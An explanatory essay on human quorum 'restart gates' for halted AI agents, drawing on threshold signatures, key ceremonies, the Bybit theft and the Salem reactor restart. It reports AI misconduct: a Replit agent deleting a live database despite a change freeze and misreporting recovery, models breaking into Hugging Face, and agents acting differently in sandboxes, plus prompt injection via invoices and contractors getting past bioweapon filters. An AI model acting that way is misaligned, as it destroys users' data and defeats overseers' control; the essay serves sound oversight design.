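Threshold signatures work without reassembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method in which each holder keeps a Shamir share and uses it only on their own device. The devices send partial results to a coordinator, which combines them into one signature.

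The same numbers show why this works. Suppose the key is 17 and the message to be signed gives a challenge of 10. A signature of this type is a random number plus the challenge times the key, here 10 × 17. Since 17 and 2 × 77 − 36 leave the same remainder when divided by 101, the first holder can compute 10 × 2 × 77, which leaves 25, and the second can compute 10 × (−36), which leaves 44. These add up to 69, the remainder of 170, and neither holder has shown the other a share.

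Sending 25 directly would still reveal the share, because anyone could divide it by 20 and get 77. Each holder therefore adds a secret random number and never reuses it. If the random numbers are 30 and 8, the holders send 55 and 52, and the coordinator's total is 107, which leaves 6. An ordinary signer with the whole key and the random number 38 would get the same result. In the real protocol, each holder uses two random numbers and commits to them in one round before signing in the next, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. An attacker who controls the coordinator and *k* − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature.

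The method has limits that matter for a restart. If a dealer creates the shares, the dealer holds the whole key at the start and must delete it, though the holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. If a chosen signer refuses or sends a wrong value, the signing stalls and the coordinator has to start again with someone else. Connolly and colleagues make no claim of security against quantum computers. An attacker with a powerful enough one could work out the whole key from public information and sign without the quorum. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it, which is harder than it sounds, as the later account of the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit explains.

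A threshold signature also looks like one person's signature, so it doesn't show which stewards approved. This is a drawback because stewards are supposed to answer for their decisions. Separate signatures, as in Schrock's draft, are therefore probably better wherever the gate can check several. Threshold signatures suit a device that can check only one, such as Petrie's licensed chips, for which several regulators could share the signing key.

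### A server that starts locked

Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys for other software, is a close parallel to the human half of a restart gate. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* explains that a Vault server always starts sealed. It can find its encrypted data but cannot read it, and it does almost nothing except report its status and accept key shares. HashiCorp's *operator init* gives the defaults as five shares and a threshold of three to unseal the server. The holders can enter their shares in any order and from different computers. One operator with full privileges can seal the server again immediately, for instance after an intrusion, but reopening it requires enough shares to meet the threshold.

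Unsealing does not check the server's state, though, so three holders can open a tampered server as easily as a sound one. They also have to unseal the server after every reboot, including harmless ones. HashiCorp suggests that most users will prefer auto-unseal, in which a trusted device or cloud service decrypts the server's root key on startup and no person takes part. In *Best Practice for Securely Storing Vault Key Shares and Initial Root Tokens*, a user on the company's forum gives the practical reason that nobody wants to be woken up to unseal a server because of the hosting provider's maintenance.

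Auto-unseal removes the human decision to unseal the server and makes a stop easier to undo. An operator can still seal the server by hand, but it stays sealed only until someone enters a quorum of recovery keys or the server restarts. Anyone able to reboot the machine can therefore undo the stop. A restart gate would have to keep its record of a halt where neither a reboot nor the agent's own administrators could erase it. The company also depends on the outside service that holds the key. If someone permanently deletes that key, the company can't recover its data, even from backups. The holders' recovery keys authorise certain administrative operations but cannot decrypt anything.

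HashiCorp's *PGP encrypted key shares* shows that initialising a Vault server prints all the key shares on one screen in readable form, unless the operator has set Vault to encrypt each share for its holder. Anyone who photographs that screen has enough shares to meet the quorum.

### A ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. IANA, the part of ICANN (the internet's naming organisation) that looks after the central registries, manages this key. It is stored in tamper-resistant devices that are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference, as a volunteer who takes part in the key ceremonies explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

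Using the root key requires three of the seven smart cards issued for a device. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns the cards to people outside IANA's staff. A staff administrator runs the ceremony from a script, and an internal witness records any departure from it. Two more people open the two safes, and an outside auditor attends. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), opening a card holder's deposit box requires both the holder's key and a guard key that the administrator keeps. The administrator may not enter the ceremony room without a witness. In normal operation, therefore, neither the card holders nor the staff can use the root key without the other group.

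This process is slow, and one ceremony in 2022 took fourteen people six hours, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. IANA tries to bring four card holders, although only three are needed. If each has a 0.9 probability of attending, inviting a fourth raises the chance that at least three attend from 73% to 95%. The schedule for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) also kept the following day free in case the first attempt failed.

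A key signing ceremony can be slow because it normally approves the working keys for three months, as IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* describes. A company cannot schedule its halts, so it could not copy this pace. It could copy the script, the witness and the outside card holders, and approve some things in advance.

### Which people should hold the keys

Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three people from payment operations could restart the agent, and all three may want it running by eight. The company could instead assign seats by role. Someone from operations would know whether the payments can wait, someone from safety would judge whether the cause of the halt is gone, and an outsider would have no stake in the deadline.

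Suppose each of three roles has two keyholders, and a restart requires one key from each role. With the earlier probabilities, at least one holder in a given role is reachable 99% of the time, and all three roles are covered 0.99³ = 97.0% of the time. An attacker also needs a key from every role and gets them with probability (1 − 0.95²)³, or 0.09%. If any three of the six keys were enough, availability would be 99.9% and the risk of compromise 0.22%. Requiring a key from each role therefore lowers availability by about three percentage points and more than halves the risk of compromise. The larger benefit is probably that people in different roles are less likely to want the same answer, which the formula does not account for.

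Shamir's scheme allows weighted shares. In his example, the company president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so with a threshold of three the president can sign alone. This gives senior people more power, but a restart needs independent signers, and no choice of weights can require one person from each role. For example, there might be two shareholders in operations and two in safety. If the four are split into two pairs, each with one person from each role, both pairs must reach the threshold, so the four people's weights must add up to at least twice the threshold. But the two operations holders must together fall short of the threshold, and so must the two safety holders, so the same four weights must add up to less than twice the threshold. The gate therefore has to check the signers' roles directly, or divide the key into one part per role and share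 each part among the people in that role.

The outsider's position is the hardest to fill because it needs someone who understands the system, is allowed to see confidential records and can be reached at any hour. Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so outsiders with the necessary knowledge do exist. But access for evaluation does not include a vote on restarts, and an evaluator that had approved a restart might later have to evaluate its own decision.

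Some holders will have a conflict of interest. Schrock's draft excludes whoever initiated the action, and a company might also exclude the engineer whose recent change is under suspicion. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one exclusion lowers availability from 99.1% to 94.8%, and a second lowers it to 72.9%. Unless the company has named substitutes beforehand, someone will be tempted to waive an exclusion when too few holders can be reached.

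Refusals need a separate rule. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block a decision, so under 3-of-5 three stewards can restart the agent even if the other two object. Shamir warns that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. If the gate treats a refusal as no response, however, the engineer can keep asking until three people agree. It would be better to show each refusal, with its reasons, to everyone asked afterwards. If the safety team should have a real veto, the gate can require the team's signature.

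Vetoes of this kind also exist at company level. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, describes the company's Safety and Security Committee as supposedly having an effective right of approval that extends to halting model releases. Such a committee could rule on a whole model, but it would be far too slow to rule on restarting a payments agent.

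### Lost keys, departures and deadlines

If one of five holders permanently loses a share, a 3-of-5 rule becomes 3-of-4. After a second loss, all three remaining holders must take part in a restart, and after a third, nobody can recover the key. HashiCorp's *Sealing best practices* recommends quarterly drills to make sure holders can respond, and linking key holding to staff records so that it changes when people leave. HashiCorp's *How to rekey vault recovery keys when using auto unseal* recommends issuing new shares when people join or leave, when the threshold changes, and on a regular schedule.

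Shamir's scheme can issue new shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. With a slope of 3, the example's shares become 20, 23 and 26. A thief who combines the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one gets 2 × 77 − 23 = 131, which is 30 modulo 101, the wrong answer. But two old shares still give the secret, 17, so the company has to change it once enough former employees to form a quorum may have kept their shares. Separate signatures are simpler here too, because the company only has to remove the departing steward from the gate's list.

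Someone who can edit the list of key holders without anyone else's approval can add three accomplices, or one person under three names. When Vault uses auto-unseal, it requires a quorum of recovery keys to replace its keys. A restart gate should be at least as strict about changes to its key holders or threshold.

Replacing a card holder for the root key is routine, and two were replaced at the Californian site during the February 2025 ceremony. Changing the key itself is a larger job because systems all over the world use it to check signatures. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) asked for public comment before any change to the key's algorithm. A restart gate would face a similar problem if thousands of chips stored the key used to check its signatures.

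Requests for approval also need a deadline, and its length largely determines availability. If half the stewards can be reached within thirty minutes and nine-tenths within four hours, 3-of-5 succeeds 50% of the time with the short deadline and 99.1% with the long one. The payments agent stopped at two and has until eight to restart, so the company can use the longer deadline. But a steward who signed at three has not seen what the engineers found at six. If the evidence changes materially, the gate should discard the existing signatures and request new ones.

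### When the halt itself endangers people

If the halted agent assigns ambulances to emergency calls, someone may die for every minute spent looking for a third steward. The best protection is a way to work without the agent, such as dispatchers who practise regularly with radios and a map. If they can't handle the load, the service needs an emergency route through the gate, often called break-glass access.

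An attacker will take the easiest route. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five holders, independently. If any one holder can restart the agent alone in an emergency, the attacker's chance of restarting it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, however strict the normal rule is. Requiring two of the five in an emergency cuts this to 2.3%. Even at night, with each holder reachable half the time, at least two would answer 81% of the time.

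The emergency route should therefore permit less than the normal one. It might start only an older, approved copy of the agent that suggests an ambulance and waits for a dispatcher to confirm. The permission could expire after an hour, with an alert to every steward and a review the next day. The stewards could approve this limited version in advance, much as the root-key ceremony approves three months of working keys. This advance approval would be an exception to the single-use approvals described earlier, so it should cover only one exact version.

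The state check should still apply in an emergency, because tampering is no less likely then. An attacker might even cause an emergency in order to use the emergency route, if that route is weaker. The service would need a clean copy ready on separate hardware in case the halted machine fails the check. It should also count how often people use the emergency route, because weekly use would mean it has become the normal way to restart the agent.

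### Two-party control of model weights

AI laboratories already require more than one person's approval for access to their models' weights, which a thief could copy and run anywhere. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI and recommended it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this arrangement, nobody has standing access to the critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, giving a business reason, and the access expires after a limited time.

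Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's May 2025 announcement of stricter safeguards, includes two-party authorisation for weight access among more than 100 security controls. An accompanying Anthropic report also mentions limits on outgoing bandwidth, which would slow any copying of the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, and Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI also requires it for infrastructure changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security to be a common element of twelve companies' policies, though that need not mean two-party control.

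Anthropic's 2023 description requires only "a coworker" as the second party. If any two of fifty engineers could open access together, and an attacker controlled each engineer with probability 0.05, the chance that at least two were compromised would be 72%. Even at 0.01, it would be about 9%. A fixed pair would be much harder to compromise, but also much harder to reach. It therefore makes sense to limit approvers to a small, named group.

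Anthropic has also limited what it expects these controls to stop. Version 2.2 of its safety policy, quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope for the ASL-3 standard. It defined them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The policy therefore did not commit Anthropic to protecting against the people who could take part in a two-party approval.

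Controlling a model's weights also does not control how the model is used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used Anthropic's models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and nobody took any weights. A restart gate has to control the model's permission to run and act, which a company can grant or misuse without anyone touching the weights.

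The laboratories have published less about who approves restarts. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most severe alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which are responsible for pausing the activity. This arrangement resembles a set of seats assigned by role. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused many research workloads and reviewed them one by one before letting them resume. Its account does not identify who approved each restart or how many people had to agree.

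## What the people approving a restart see and sign

A quorum rule sets how many signatures a restart needs. But a signature shows only that a person or program used a particular key to sign a particular string of bytes. The keyholder may not have been the one who used the key, or may not have known what the bytes meant.

Genuine signatures can authorise a theft. In October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). They had gained access to an internal service that could request signatures. Binance's early findings included no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked, according to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026). The attackers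 apparently didn't need to steal the keys because they could get Binance's own systems to use them.

### What an approval must cover

Suppose the engineer sends the stewards a message: "Payments agent ready to restart. Approve?" Signing it would leave almost every detail unspecified, including which version will start and what it will be allowed to do.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approvals for AI agents, distinguishes approving a goal from approving an exact effect. "Fix grades and notify everyone" is a goal, and the agent works out whose grades to change, and to what, after it has permission. The lecture's example request lists one quiz, one student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions. A request to restart a halted system needs similar detail.

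| What the approval specifies | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model and configuration | Someone changes the settings after the stewards sign, and the gate starts a version they never reviewed |
| The permissions restored | The agent gets back everything it had before, including the access it misused |
| The scope of work | Approval for tonight's supplier payments also covers tomorrow's, or a different job |
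| The incident being closed | The signatures also clear a second alarm that nobody has investigated |
| A one-time challenge | Someone reuses an old approval after a new halt |
| An expiry time | Someone uses the approval hours later, when the facts have changed |

The challenge described earlier combined the machine's measurement *m*, a random number *n* and an expiry time *t*. Adding the permissions *p*, the scope of work *w* and the incident *i* gives

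*c* = hash(*m*, *p*, *w*, *i*, *n*, *t*)

If anyone changes one digit of a payment limit, *c* changes and the signatures already collected no longer match. European payment rules apply the same principle to bank customers. Syed and colleagues explain that the code authorising a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

The Binance theft also shows that an open-ended permission can stay in force after a halt. According to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, the attackers used the signing service to give their own program partial rights over one of the exchange's Ethereum wallets. Binance then suspended withdrawals, but those rights were already on the blockchain and didn't depend on its withdrawal system, so the company had to prepare and send separate transactions to revoke them. The last unauthorised transfer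 went through almost four hours after the first.

A restart approval therefore needs both a deadline for starting and an end time for the permissions. UT Austin's sample approval expires after fifteen minutes, which suits one person at a desk but not three stewards who wake at different times. The gate could give the stewards an hour or two to sign, allow fifteen minutes between the last signature and the start, and issue credentials that expire at half past eight.

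Stewards may also want to approve less than the engineer asked for. Sato's protocol includes "approval with constraints" as a decision type and gives the example of a cancer doctor who approves the next cycle of chemotherapy only within a certain time window. In a quorum, a constraint changes what everyone is approving, so the stewards who have already signed must sign again.

### The Bybit theft

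A request can contain every necessary field and still fail if the stewards see something different from what they sign. Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion this way in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group.

Bybit kept a large store of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. At least three authorised people had to sign each transfer out of it. They reviewed each transaction on a web page supplied by another company, Safe, and signed it with their own wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack on this wallet from the altered web page and the public blockchain.

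The attackers got into the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter the code behind the page. The new code worked normally for everyone except Bybit. On 21 February, Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine internal transfer out of the cold wallet. When a signer went to approve it, the code took these steps:

1. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction.
2. It replaced the contents with a transaction written by the attackers.
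3. It sent the replacement to the signer's wallet, which signed it.
4. It put the genuine transaction back on the record, with the signature from the replacement attached.

Because of the last step, Rivas and colleagues infer, the other signers also saw the intended transfer on the page.

The transaction they actually signed made the cold wallet run a small program written by the attackers, using the wallet's own authority. The program had a function called "transfer", like the standard function for sending tokens, but instead of moving money it overwrote the entry that determined which code controlled the wallet. This put the attackers' code in control, and they emptied the wallet of 401,347 ether and other assets.

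The signers had one more chance to notice the tampering on their own hardware wallets. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis faults them for approving without checking the full details on the device. The criticism is fair, but the details were hard to read. Rivas and colleagues displayed a genuine and a tampered request side by side in common wallet software, and both consisted largely of long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was the operation type, which was 1 instead of the usual 0. Bybit had also signed a legitimate type 1 transaction that January, so even a careful signer might have approved this one.

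*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the security firm Sygnia found the altered code in the browser caches of all three signers. The attackers had planted it two days before the theft and removed it two minutes after. According to Bybit (2025), investigators found no intrusion in the exchange's own systems. The wallet also checked the signatures, which were valid for the transaction it received.

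### Three signers and one display

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given display. If three signers use three independent displays, the chance of deceiving all of them is one in a million. If they share one display, it is one in a hundred, however many signers there are. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) identifies the lack of independent checks on a transaction's context as one of Bybit's weaknesses. When a company restarts an agent, the shared display would probably be the incident dashboard or a chat channel.

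The obvious remedy is to give stewards separate displays, made by different suppliers and running on different devices. Every group able to approve a restart must include at least one steward with an independent display. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three stewards need one, because if only two had them, the other three could approve a restart using only the compromised display. In general, a *k*-of-*n* rule requires *n* − *k* + 1 independent displays. Each must also get the request directly from the gate, since displays that copy from the same dashboard will show the same false information.

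Another remedy is for the signing device itself to produce a readable summary from the exact bytes it is about to sign. Some hardware wallets could do part of this in 2025, but they could not explain an instruction nested inside another, which is where the attackers had put theirs. Protos' *2025's biggest crypto hacks* describes a "clear signing" feature that the wallet maker Ledger introduced in response to the problem. Rivas and colleagues favour a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers, because a device can describe those in plain words.

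The most useful lesson for restart gates is probably to limit what a request can contain. A small device can show little more than a fingerprint of a request that may include any script or setting. When requests can only select from a short list of permissions and limits, the device can show the selection in words, such as "may pay listed suppliers, up to £25,000 each". Syed and colleagues propose that the signing side refuse any transaction whose effects it can't fully interpret, and that ordinary approvals be unable to change who controls the wallet. A restart approval should likewise be unable to change the list of stewards or turn off the monitor.

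Stewards can also confirm a request through a second channel, such as a phone call, but a call helps only if it covers the right details. If one Bybit signer had called another to ask whether there was a transfer to approve, the other could truthfully have said yes. They needed to compare codes that their devices had computed from the bytes awaiting signature. The codes also need to be long enough that an attacker can't vary some unimportant detail until a harmful request produces the same code. A good graphics card could find such a match in seconds for eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion codes, but twenty characters would make that search impractical.

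These checks fail if the attacker controls where the request originates. Syed and colleagues tested a small model of their design on artificial payment records. It rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When they compromised the component that certifies what the customer wants, malicious requests got through, but a separate spending limit still capped the total. So a restart should have a limit that doesn't depend on the stewards understanding the request.

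### Checking again after approval

In the simplest design for agent approvals, a human's approval is enough to release an action the software has put on hold. The *UPA* software described earlier works this way. The design prevents an agent from taking a serious step that nobody has looked at, has few parts that can break, and lets a sensible person approve an unusual but harmless action that no rule anticipated. However, a mistaken or deceived approver can release any held action.

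Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a control layer for agents in which approval never releases an action directly. The software evaluates each proposed action *A* against the current rules *P* and the current state of the system *S*:

Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*) = permit, defer or deny

If the rules require a person's approval, the first result is "defer" and the action waits. When the person approves, the software records the approval in *S* and evaluates the same action again. The action runs only if the result is now "permit".

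Suppose the stewards approve the restart at 6:30, and at 6:40 the security team bans the agent's software version because of a newly discovered flaw. A direct release at 6:45 would still start the agent, but Faramesh would deny the restart. It would also deny a restart that the stewards had no authority to approve. A two-key restart follows similar logic.

A direct-release system can get part of this protection by rechecking the facts. In UT Austin's lecture, the program confirms just before it acts that the files and recipients are still the ones the person reviewed. If they aren't, it stops and prepares a new request. This check detects a changed recipient, but it won't detect a changed rule unless the program also evaluates the rules again.

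A second evaluation of the transaction might have stopped the attack on Bybit. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares transactions with predefined policies, and a rule allowing only ordinary transfers to Bybit's own addresses would have caught the substitution. But the attackers submitted the signed transaction to the network themselves, so this check would have worked only if the wallet refused transactions that the service had not approved.

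Faramesh denies everything when it can't complete an evaluation, so a fault in the rule engine would keep a sound agent halted whatever the stewards decided. A harmful restart that complies with the rules would go ahead once the stewards approved it. Fatmi's guarantees also don't cover misuse by people with privileged access, such as someone who edits the rules.

In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, the software rejected all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated version of the rules. But the reported coverage in normal running was 99.93%, which by Fatmi's definition means about seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately. A restart gate should block every attempt that lacks a valid permit, even when something is faulty.

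### When an AI writes the summary

A steward approving a restart at six in the morning won't read the whole log, so they will need a summary. An AI will often write it, perhaps even the one that the monitor halted.

UT Austin's lecture gives a good reason not to rely on the halted agent's own account. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, ran a destructive command on a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. It deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent admitted the deletion but told the user that the data could not be restored, when in fact the restoration worked. The agent may have been mistaken rather than lying, but a steward who believed it could still have made a bad decision.

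A halted agent's account may still be useful because it can suggest where to look in the log. But the stewards shouldn't treat any of it as established until someone has checked it against records the agent could not edit. Faramesh is stricter and discards an agent's written justification before evaluating an action. That makes sense for an automated check, but people deciding on a restart need some explanation of what happened.

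Having a different AI write the summary is better, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a planted instruction in an invoice misled the payments agent, the summariser will read the same invoice in the log and might be misled too. Two models from one company may also make similar mistakes. And if all the stewards read the same summary, they are in effect sharing a display, even on separate devices.

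Omissions are particularly hard to catch. A steward can check a summary's statement that the agent contacted no outside systems, but won't know to check a connection that the summary leaves out. Sato's protocol requires the software to show people all governance-relevant information and treats suppression by any party as a violation. Someone still has to decide what is relevant, so the rule is hard to enforce for a written summary. Ordinary code can at least produce complete lists of the agent's connections, password requests and payments, with no AI choosing what to include.

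The device should take the restart's permissions and limits from the request itself, not from the summary. Each claim in the summary should link to the log entry that supports it, and at least one steward should read the important entries before seeing the summary. The request should also include a fingerprint of the summary so that investigators can later establish what the stewards read.

### A sample restart request

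A one-page request for the payments agent might look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Action | Start the supplier-payments agent once |
| Incident to close | No. 212: the monitor halted the agent at 02:00 after it asked for a password to the payroll system |
| Probable cause | An instruction hidden in an invoice from a new supplier |
| Model and configuration | Release 5.3; the independent check matched the model, program, settings and notes to the copy approved on 1 December |
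| Changes since the halt | The engineer removed all six invoices from the new supplier and restored the agent's notes from 1 December |
| Permissions restored | Read invoices; send payment files to the bank |
| Permissions withheld | Request passwords; send email; start sub-agents |
| Scope of work | The 143 invoices on the attached list, up to £25,000 each and £610,000 in total, and only if the supplier's bank details have not changed since 1 December |
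| Time limits | Sign by 07:00; start within 15 minutes of the last signature; all permissions end at 08:30 |
| Still unknown | Whether other suppliers' invoices contain similar instructions |
| If the stewards refuse | A clerk sends the 20 most urgent payments by hand before 08:00, and the rest wait a day |
| Who wrote this | The on-call engineer, who cannot approve it; an AI other than the halted agent drafted the attached summary |
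| One-time challenge | Generated by the gate; each device computes and displays a 20-character code for the whole request |
| Decision | Operations, safety and the outside steward each approve, approve with constraints, or refuse with reasons |

The entry on refusal matters because stewards will find it harder to refuse if they think refusing means no supplier gets paid. The page should also list the unknowns, for a similar reason. The next section discusses the evidence that determines whether they are serious enough to prevent a restart.

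Suppose the operations steward signs at 06:20. Ten minutes later the safety steward adds a constraint that the agent must stop after ten payments so someone can check them. This changes the code, so the operations steward signs again. The outside steward compares codes with both of them by phone and signs at 06:50.

At 06:45, a supplier on the list changes its bank details. When the gate rechecks the request before starting the agent, it drops that supplier's one invoice and goes ahead with the other 142. It doesn't need new signatures, because the stewards had already signed the condition about bank details. If they had signed only the list, the gate would have had to either pay a new, unchecked account or wake everyone again. Adding an invoice would always require a new request.

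The agent sends ten payments and stops. It reports that all ten succeeded, but the safety steward waits for the bank's own record. At 07:20 the record shows that the right amounts went to the right accounts, so the safety steward lets the agent send the remaining 132.

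## Deciding that a restart is safe

A restart can be dangerous even when the request the stewards receive is complete and accurate. In February 1983, operators at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor whose automatic shutdown had just failed. Nobody at the plant knew about the failure, because an operator had stopped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. Three days later the automatic shutdown failed again.

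### The failure at Salem

When a reactor's protection system detects a dangerous condition, it opens circuit breakers that cut the power holding up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and the nuclear reaction stops. Engineers call this a trip. Salem's Unit 1 had two of these breakers, and either could stop the reactor alone. An automatic signal opened each breaker through a latch. The manual switch also worked through a second mechanism, so the operators could still stop the reactor when both latches stuck.

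In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) gave the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) their staff's account of the events. On 22 February an electrical fault disabled control of the water supply to the steam generators. Within twenty seconds the water was low enough to trigger an automatic signal to shut down the reactor. The shift supervisor ordered a manual shutdown at about the same time, and the reactor stopped. The operators then cleared the alarm panel without noting what had set it off. A computer had recorded that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, but nobody spotted this in the printout.

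On 25 February, during start-up, the water fell too low again and neither breaker opened. The operators stopped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the signal, but took about half an hour to recognise that the automatic trip had failed. The next day, prompted by questions from the NRC, the company reread the printout from 22 February and found the earlier failure.

According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem. Another lesson in operating experience*, no US commercial plant had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal before the two events at Salem. The reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine, for starting the plant with broken safety equipment.

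The company had already tried to repair the latches. In January one breaker at Salem's other reactor had failed to open, and the company blamed dirt and corrosion. Workers cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the latches, including those on Unit 1, while a representative of the manufacturer supervised. On 20 February both of Unit 1's breakers worked in real shutdowns, but two days later both failed. The repair hadn't worked, even though the company had a plausible cause, expert supervision and a successful trial. The work orders had also described the job as unrelated to safety, so it needed no quality review.

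### What the regulator wanted to see

The NRC's staff divided the remaining work into what the company had to finish before restarting and what could wait. The company had to identify the cause of the failure first, but it could install a new switch with a firmly attached handle later, even though the old handle had come off in an operator's hand on 22 February.

The cause of the failures was hard to establish because workers had lubricated the failed parts soon after the second failure. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, could not rule out friction, since the new lubricant would have hidden it, and nobody could make the parts fail again. The NRC's staff eventually concluded that the main cause was wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. They considered this explanation good enough for a restart, with more testing to follow.

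The company fitted new latch mechanisms. Each had to work 25 times at the manufacturer's and ten more times after installation, with no failures. This sounds convincing, but a mechanism that fails one time in twenty would still pass all 35 tests with probability 0.95<sup>35</sup>, or 17%. More generally, after *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

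*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*p* is about 8% for 35 tests and 0.15% for 2,000. The NRC's staff expected a longer bench test after the restart, and wanted a detailed justification if the company proposed fewer than 2,000 cycles. Tests on new parts also provide little evidence about a fault that develops with wear, so the company agreed to repeat three short checks within the 24 hours before every start-up.

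The staff also examined whether operators would notice another failure. At least ten lights on the panel meant to alert them appeared to have burnt out. The company had retrained all 56 licensed operators, but in a sample of five written tests, only one trainee had correctly listed the seven steps for stopping the reactor by hand. The company promised that every operator would perform those steps in the control room or a simulator before the restart. Another trainee had scored 93% on one test and 73% on a second, and passed because the average was above 80%. Dircks objects that an average doesn't show that someone understands both subjects. A restart gate that multiplies scores together has the same flaw.

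NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28, went to every US nuclear plant in July. It asked how plants ensured that the causes of an unplanned shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". Salem's operators could have explained why the water level fell on 22 February, but they had missed how the safety equipment responded.

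NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* describes what the staff considered good practice for this post-trip review. Before a restart, the review team should have

- determined the root cause and the sequence of events;
- corrected the cause, at least for the near term;
- confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits;
- found no new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

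If any of these is missing, the decision moves to an independent committee. The plant should also preserve the physical evidence the committee would need. Salem's workers failed to do this when they lubricated the latches.

A senior member of the shift leads the review with an engineer trained in how reactors behave during sudden changes, and both must agree to the restart. If either refuses, the reactor stays shut down until the committee has reviewed the trip. This is close to a 2-of-2 quorum, except that a refusal sends the case on for further review instead of ending it. The engineer can therefore get the case to the committee without having to persuade a more senior colleague.

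The programme that the NRC accepted from Salem itself was less strict. It gave final authority over a restart to the operations manager, who has an interest in running the plant. A separate department reviewed every trip, and a committee reviewed those whose cause remained uncertain.

### A checklist for the payments agent

Salem's failures and the NRC's response suggest five conditions for restarting a halted AI agent.

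| Condition | What went wrong at Salem | Good evidence for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Staff knew why the water fell but not that the breakers had failed | A copy of the halted agent asks for the password again when engineers give it the suspect invoice |
| Tested repair | The January repair passed in real use and failed two days later | The repaired agent reads the same invoice, and variations on it, many times without asking |
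| Working monitoring | The computer recorded the failure, but nobody noticed | Engineers stage a harmless password request, and the monitor cuts the agent off |
| Independent review | The repair needed no quality review | Someone who neither built nor repaired the agent reads the log and is free to refuse |
| Limited return | The reactor went through an ordinary start-up with broken breakers | The agent makes ten payments under low limits, then waits |

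Engineers would have to test the agent's behaviour to find out whether a repair worked, because an attestation can show only that the right software is loaded. They would run the tests in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no connection to the real bank. Suppose the halted version asks for the password in 40 of 100 trials with the suspect invoice, and the repaired version never asks in 100 trials. The repair has clearly made a difference, although by the formula above the repaired version might still ask up to 3% of the time. If the halted version doesn't ask in the sandbox either, the engineers haven't reproduced the fault, and the repaired version's clean record is almost no evidence that the repair worked, which would leave them in the same position as the investigators with Salem's lubricated latches.

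A sandbox test can also miss a fault that appears only in real use. The agent may behave differently if it can tell that the bank is fake, or the fault may depend on an email that the testers didn't think to include.

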